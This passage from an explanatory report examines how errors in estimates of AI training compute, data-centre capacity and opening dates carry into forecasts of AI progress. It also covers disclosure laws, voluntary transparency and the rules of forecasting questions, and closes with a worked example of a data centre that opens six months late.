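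California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is more informative. If SB 53 had been in effect when GPT-4.5 came out, a statement that the law applied to the model could have helped settle which of Epoch AI's two estimates was closer, since they fall on either side of the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect about 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, so this threshold will become less informative too. They also consider a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, which would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but regulators would need to know the size of that run to apply it.

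The EU's public summary of training content can be used to calculate a minimum for training compute. Developers report the amount of text in broad bands, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, that band would imply at least 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP, about two thirds of the token method's estimate. Developers must also give the latest date on which they collected training data, which serves as an official knowledge cut-off.

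### Publishing compute voluntarily

Few developers voluntarily disclose what the laws don't require. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 items. In its first edition, in 2023, developers earned an average of 17 percent of the points for compute. The criteria have changed since, but training compute was still among the weakest areas in the December 2025 edition, when the average total score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI tied for last with 14. Musk's posts about Grok's schedule add little to xAI's score because the index is based on documented facts about data, compute and testing.

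Publishing training compute would let outsiders correct their estimates and learn which of their methods work, as DeepSeek's figures did for DeepSeek-V3. It would also show whether a delayed model was larger than its predecessor or just took longer.

Developers have reasons to withhold this information. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, hardware and training compute. A competitor that knew a model's training compute could estimate what the training cost and judge how efficient the developer's methods were. The exact locations and capacities of clusters could also help an attacker. Readers can also misinterpret published figures, as many did with the $5.6 million training cost reported for DeepSeek-V3.

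These objections are stronger for future schedules than for finished models. Competitors can use a start date announced in advance to predict when the next product will arrive, and a company that misses the date may have to explain the delay to investors. A compute total published after release reveals much less about plans, and a developer that sells the model in Europe has already had to calculate that total for the Commission. Five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require reports on how developers use their computing capacity, which goes well beyond a single total for each model.

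## How errors in compute and dates carry into forecasts

To judge how far an error in a compute estimate could move a forecast, it helps to convert the error into time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor *k* is wrong by

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error equals about 8 months of growth (ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years) and a tenfold error about 17 months. The conversion also works in reverse. A developer that trains a model six months late, at the size it originally planned, is behind the trend by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

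A model whose compute estimate has Epoch AI's most confident grade (within a factor of 3) could therefore be up to 8 months ahead of or behind its estimated place on the trend. For a speculative estimate (within a factor of about 31), the gap could be more than two years in either direction.

The slower a quantity grows, the more time an error of a given size represents.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Error of 1.4 times | Error of 3 times | Six-month slip |
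|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 2.5 months | 8 months | Factor of 2.2 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 3.4 months | 11 months | Factor of 1.8 |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 4.4 months | 14 months | Factor of 1.6 |
| IT power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 4.9 months | 16 months | Factor of 1.5 |

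The growth rates are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for training compute, so a tenfold error in compute could equal 15 to 20 months of growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. The rate of 5 times a year is therefore partly an extrapolation for the period forecasters care about most.

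Growth in training compute may also slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have grown about 1.4 times longer each year. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further won't be worthwhile. If developers didn't make up for this with more chips, compute growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and a tenfold error in compute would then equal 22 months of growth.

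The formula assumes smooth growth, but capacity often arrives in jumps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing capacity of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The whole industry takes about nine months to double its quarterly sales of computing capacity.

### Which data centre is largest

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate comes from only ten record-setting observations. When the researchers randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most of the results showed the record growing by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 a year, which means doubling about every five to ten months.

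If an observer knows the type of chip but overestimates a site's power by a factor of 1.4, the estimate of computing capacity will be too high by the same factor. With a seven-month doubling time, that error equals about 3.4 months of growth, close to the three-month threshold that SynMax used to count a project as delayed. An error in measuring a site can therefore look like a construction delay.

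Small leads mean little with errors of this size. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the site with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's data changed five times, among Microsoft's site in Atlanta, Amazon's in New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its capacity estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and only one of the new leaders exceeded the previous one by more than that factor. In February, Prometheus took the lead with 490,000 H100-equivalents against 470,000, then lost it 24 days later. Epoch AI gives its opening dates a margin of error of three months either way, so the true order may have been different.

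The same caution applies to rankings by power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had about 10 percent more power than Colossus 2. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, there was only about a 60 percent chance that New Carlisle really had more power. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 enough to reverse the order.

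Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is much more certain. Its 1.475 million H100-equivalents are 1.8 times the 820,000 that Epoch AI projected for New Carlisle from June. With errors of a factor of 1.3, there is about a 98 percent chance that Colossus 2 is actually ahead. Even so, a lead in capacity at one site doesn't show who can train the largest model.

Extending the trend can also give the wrong date for the next record. The fitted line puts the largest site at about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in July 2027, roughly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. But Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, with growth returning to the trend around the end of 2027. A forecaster who took slow growth in the first half of 2027 as evidence of a lasting slowdown would be ignoring construction already under way.

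### When growth slows instead of starting late

A late data centre shifts a forecast by a limited amount, but slower compute growth delays each later milestone by more than the one before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the second case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

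Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon as depending on training compute and on how efficiently developers use it. Developers improve efficiency through experiments, which also need compute. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two rates are proportional, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

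Suppose a system can handle one-hour tasks today. The table compares a six-month delay with a permanent slowdown that lengthens the doubling time from 7 to 14 months.

| Milestone | Original forecast | After a six-month slip | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.2 years |
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.3 years | 4.8 years | 8.6 years |

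Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. With this slowdown, the projected date for AI systems to complete month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. If the systems have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

Overestimating compute by the same factor every year doesn't affect this kind of forecast. Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and what utilisation it achieved. If their compute figures were twice the true values in every year, the growth rate would be unchanged. If the figures were instead correct in 2018 but the overestimate grew steadily to a factor of two by 2025, they would overestimate past growth by about 8 percent on a logarithmic scale, and so underestimate how much each further doubling of compute adds.

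The evidence for a stable link between compute and task length comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used similar methods and varied the compute. A single slope fitted the results well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

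The model's strongest assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits research. When human staff are added to the model, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI systems can now do research work too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, and METR found faster progress inside Anthropic. More spending doesn't prove that research is going faster, but if the agents can replace some of the experiments, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the model predicts.

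Other forecasts are much more sensitive to small errors. Epoch AI, for example, considers when OpenAI and Anthropic might run out of chips to take over from other users. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's operating AI capacity and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

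The growth factor *g* in this forecast is only 1.33 because it measures the two companies' growth relative to everyone else's. Epoch AI puts operating capacity at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to go into service, and 12 million if they take two. The extra three months of lag would raise the companies' share by a third and bring the forecast date forward by a year.

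### Forecasting questions when developers stop disclosing

Some forecasts are public questions with fixed rules for deciding the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The organisers first look for a statement by the developer, then for an estimate by Epoch AI. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, they consult experts.

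Compute alone would make "yes" look very likely. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2025. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the trend would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2027, just before the deadline.

A year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known to Epoch AI. Forecasters therefore have to predict whether a run will be disclosed as well as whether it will happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a large enough run has a 95 percent chance of happening, and that a statement or estimate then has a 60 percent chance of confirming it. The chance of a confirmed "yes" is 57 percent, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the run will be confirmed.

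GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says it trained on more than 100,000 chips, could be such a case. If the chips were 100,000 GB200s running at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, they would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. The chip count alone therefore doesn't show whether the model passed the threshold, since a four-month run would pass it and a two-month run would not.

If a developer discloses nothing, the RAND Forecasting Initiative waits for Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI may publish estimates for other models and not for that one, as happened with GPT-5, and the rules don't say how long the organisers would wait.

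They also ignore Epoch AI's confidence grades. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a model was trained with 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP. The question would resolve as "yes", but if errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that the model used less than 10²⁷ FLOP is about 39 percent for an estimate with the most confident grade and about 47 percent for a speculative one.

The organisers will void the question if a late disclosure shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10²⁷ FLOP. Voiding a question leaves no record of whether the forecasters were right. In January 2025, Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts, annulled a compute question that its users had put at 90 percent.

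Disclosure also affects forecasts of how many large models exist. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, counting only those whose compute it can estimate. If developers disclose less, the count could fall below the projection even if they train as many models as expected.

### From less compute to less capability

GPT-5 suggests that a compute shortfall does not always mean an equal delay in capability. If compute grew fivefold each year, a model released in August 2025 should have used about twice as much as GPT-4.5, which came out in February. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which would put it more than five months behind that trend. It still set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

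One reply is that GPT-5 still needed a lot of compute for experiments, so a shortage of research chips could have a delayed effect. GPT-4.5 came out about nine months after its main training run probably began, so a shortage that disrupts experiments in the spring may not affect products until the following year.

Whitfill and colleagues give figures for estimating both effects. Halving only the training run's compute would shorten the tasks a model can handle by about 27 percent, which equals a little over three months of progress if task length doubles every seven months. If the developer also had half as much compute for experiments but kept all its staff, the loss would eventually grow to about four months. These estimates are rough because the figure for the effect of training compute comes from the Llama and Qwen models, which lack the newer reasoning methods.

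Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with a fixed budget could then buy only 77 percent as many hours, a loss equal to about two months of growth in training compute, even if every data centre opened on time. But newer chips may ease the pressure more than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

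### A worked update for a site that is six months late

Suppose a forecaster learns that a one-gigawatt data centre will open six months late. The developer had planned to start a 100-day training run on opening day. In one case, the site was to provide three quarters of the developer's capacity, and older, smaller sites the rest. In the other, it is one of five equal sites, and the other four are already running.

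| | Only large site | One of five |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity available during the delay | 25% of plan | 80% of plan |
| Delay to training if the run uses every chip | 4.5 months | 25 days |
| Delay if the run needs half the planned capacity | 3 months | None |
| Delay if the developer waits for the site | 6 months | 6 months, but with little reason to wait |

If the developer has only one large site, the first delay is less than six months because the developer can begin training on its older chips. In six months, the older chips do almost 46 days of the planned work, and the full set of chips finishes the remaining 54 days. With five sites, the developer can run the other four for 125 days instead of 100. These figures assume that engineers can add chips during a run and link the sites together, and that the developer can spare the chips from research and serving users in the meantime.

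The forecaster should then subtract any delay already included in the forecast. The three sites known to have reached a gigawatt in 2026 did so up to four months later than Epoch AI had expected, so a forecast could reasonably have included a two-month delay from the start. If the run uses every chip, a two-month slip delays training by about 45 days when the late site is the only large one, and by about 12 days when it is one of five. The news therefore adds about three months to the forecast in the first case and two weeks in the second.

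Chips may not limit the schedule, since reinforcement learning or safety testing could delay the model anyway. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that chips are the limit should move the expected release date by about two months if the site is the only large one, and by nine days if it is one of five.

Real developers fall between these cases. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites had roughly 80 to 90 percent of xAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so a long delay at either would have mattered a great deal. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's Abilene site at about 250,000, or 15 percent of that total.

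A forecaster should move an opening date by less if the delay is a revised estimate from satellite images than if the company or its builder has confirmed it. For sites that have never held the record, Epoch AI expects its opening dates to be within six months of the truth only 80 percent of the time.

When one company's site is delayed, a forecast of when the first developer will reach a certain capability should change less than a forecast for that company, because a competitor may get there first. The exception is a delay with a shared cause, such as a turbine shortage, which is also a reason to expect competitors' sites that need the same equipment to open later.
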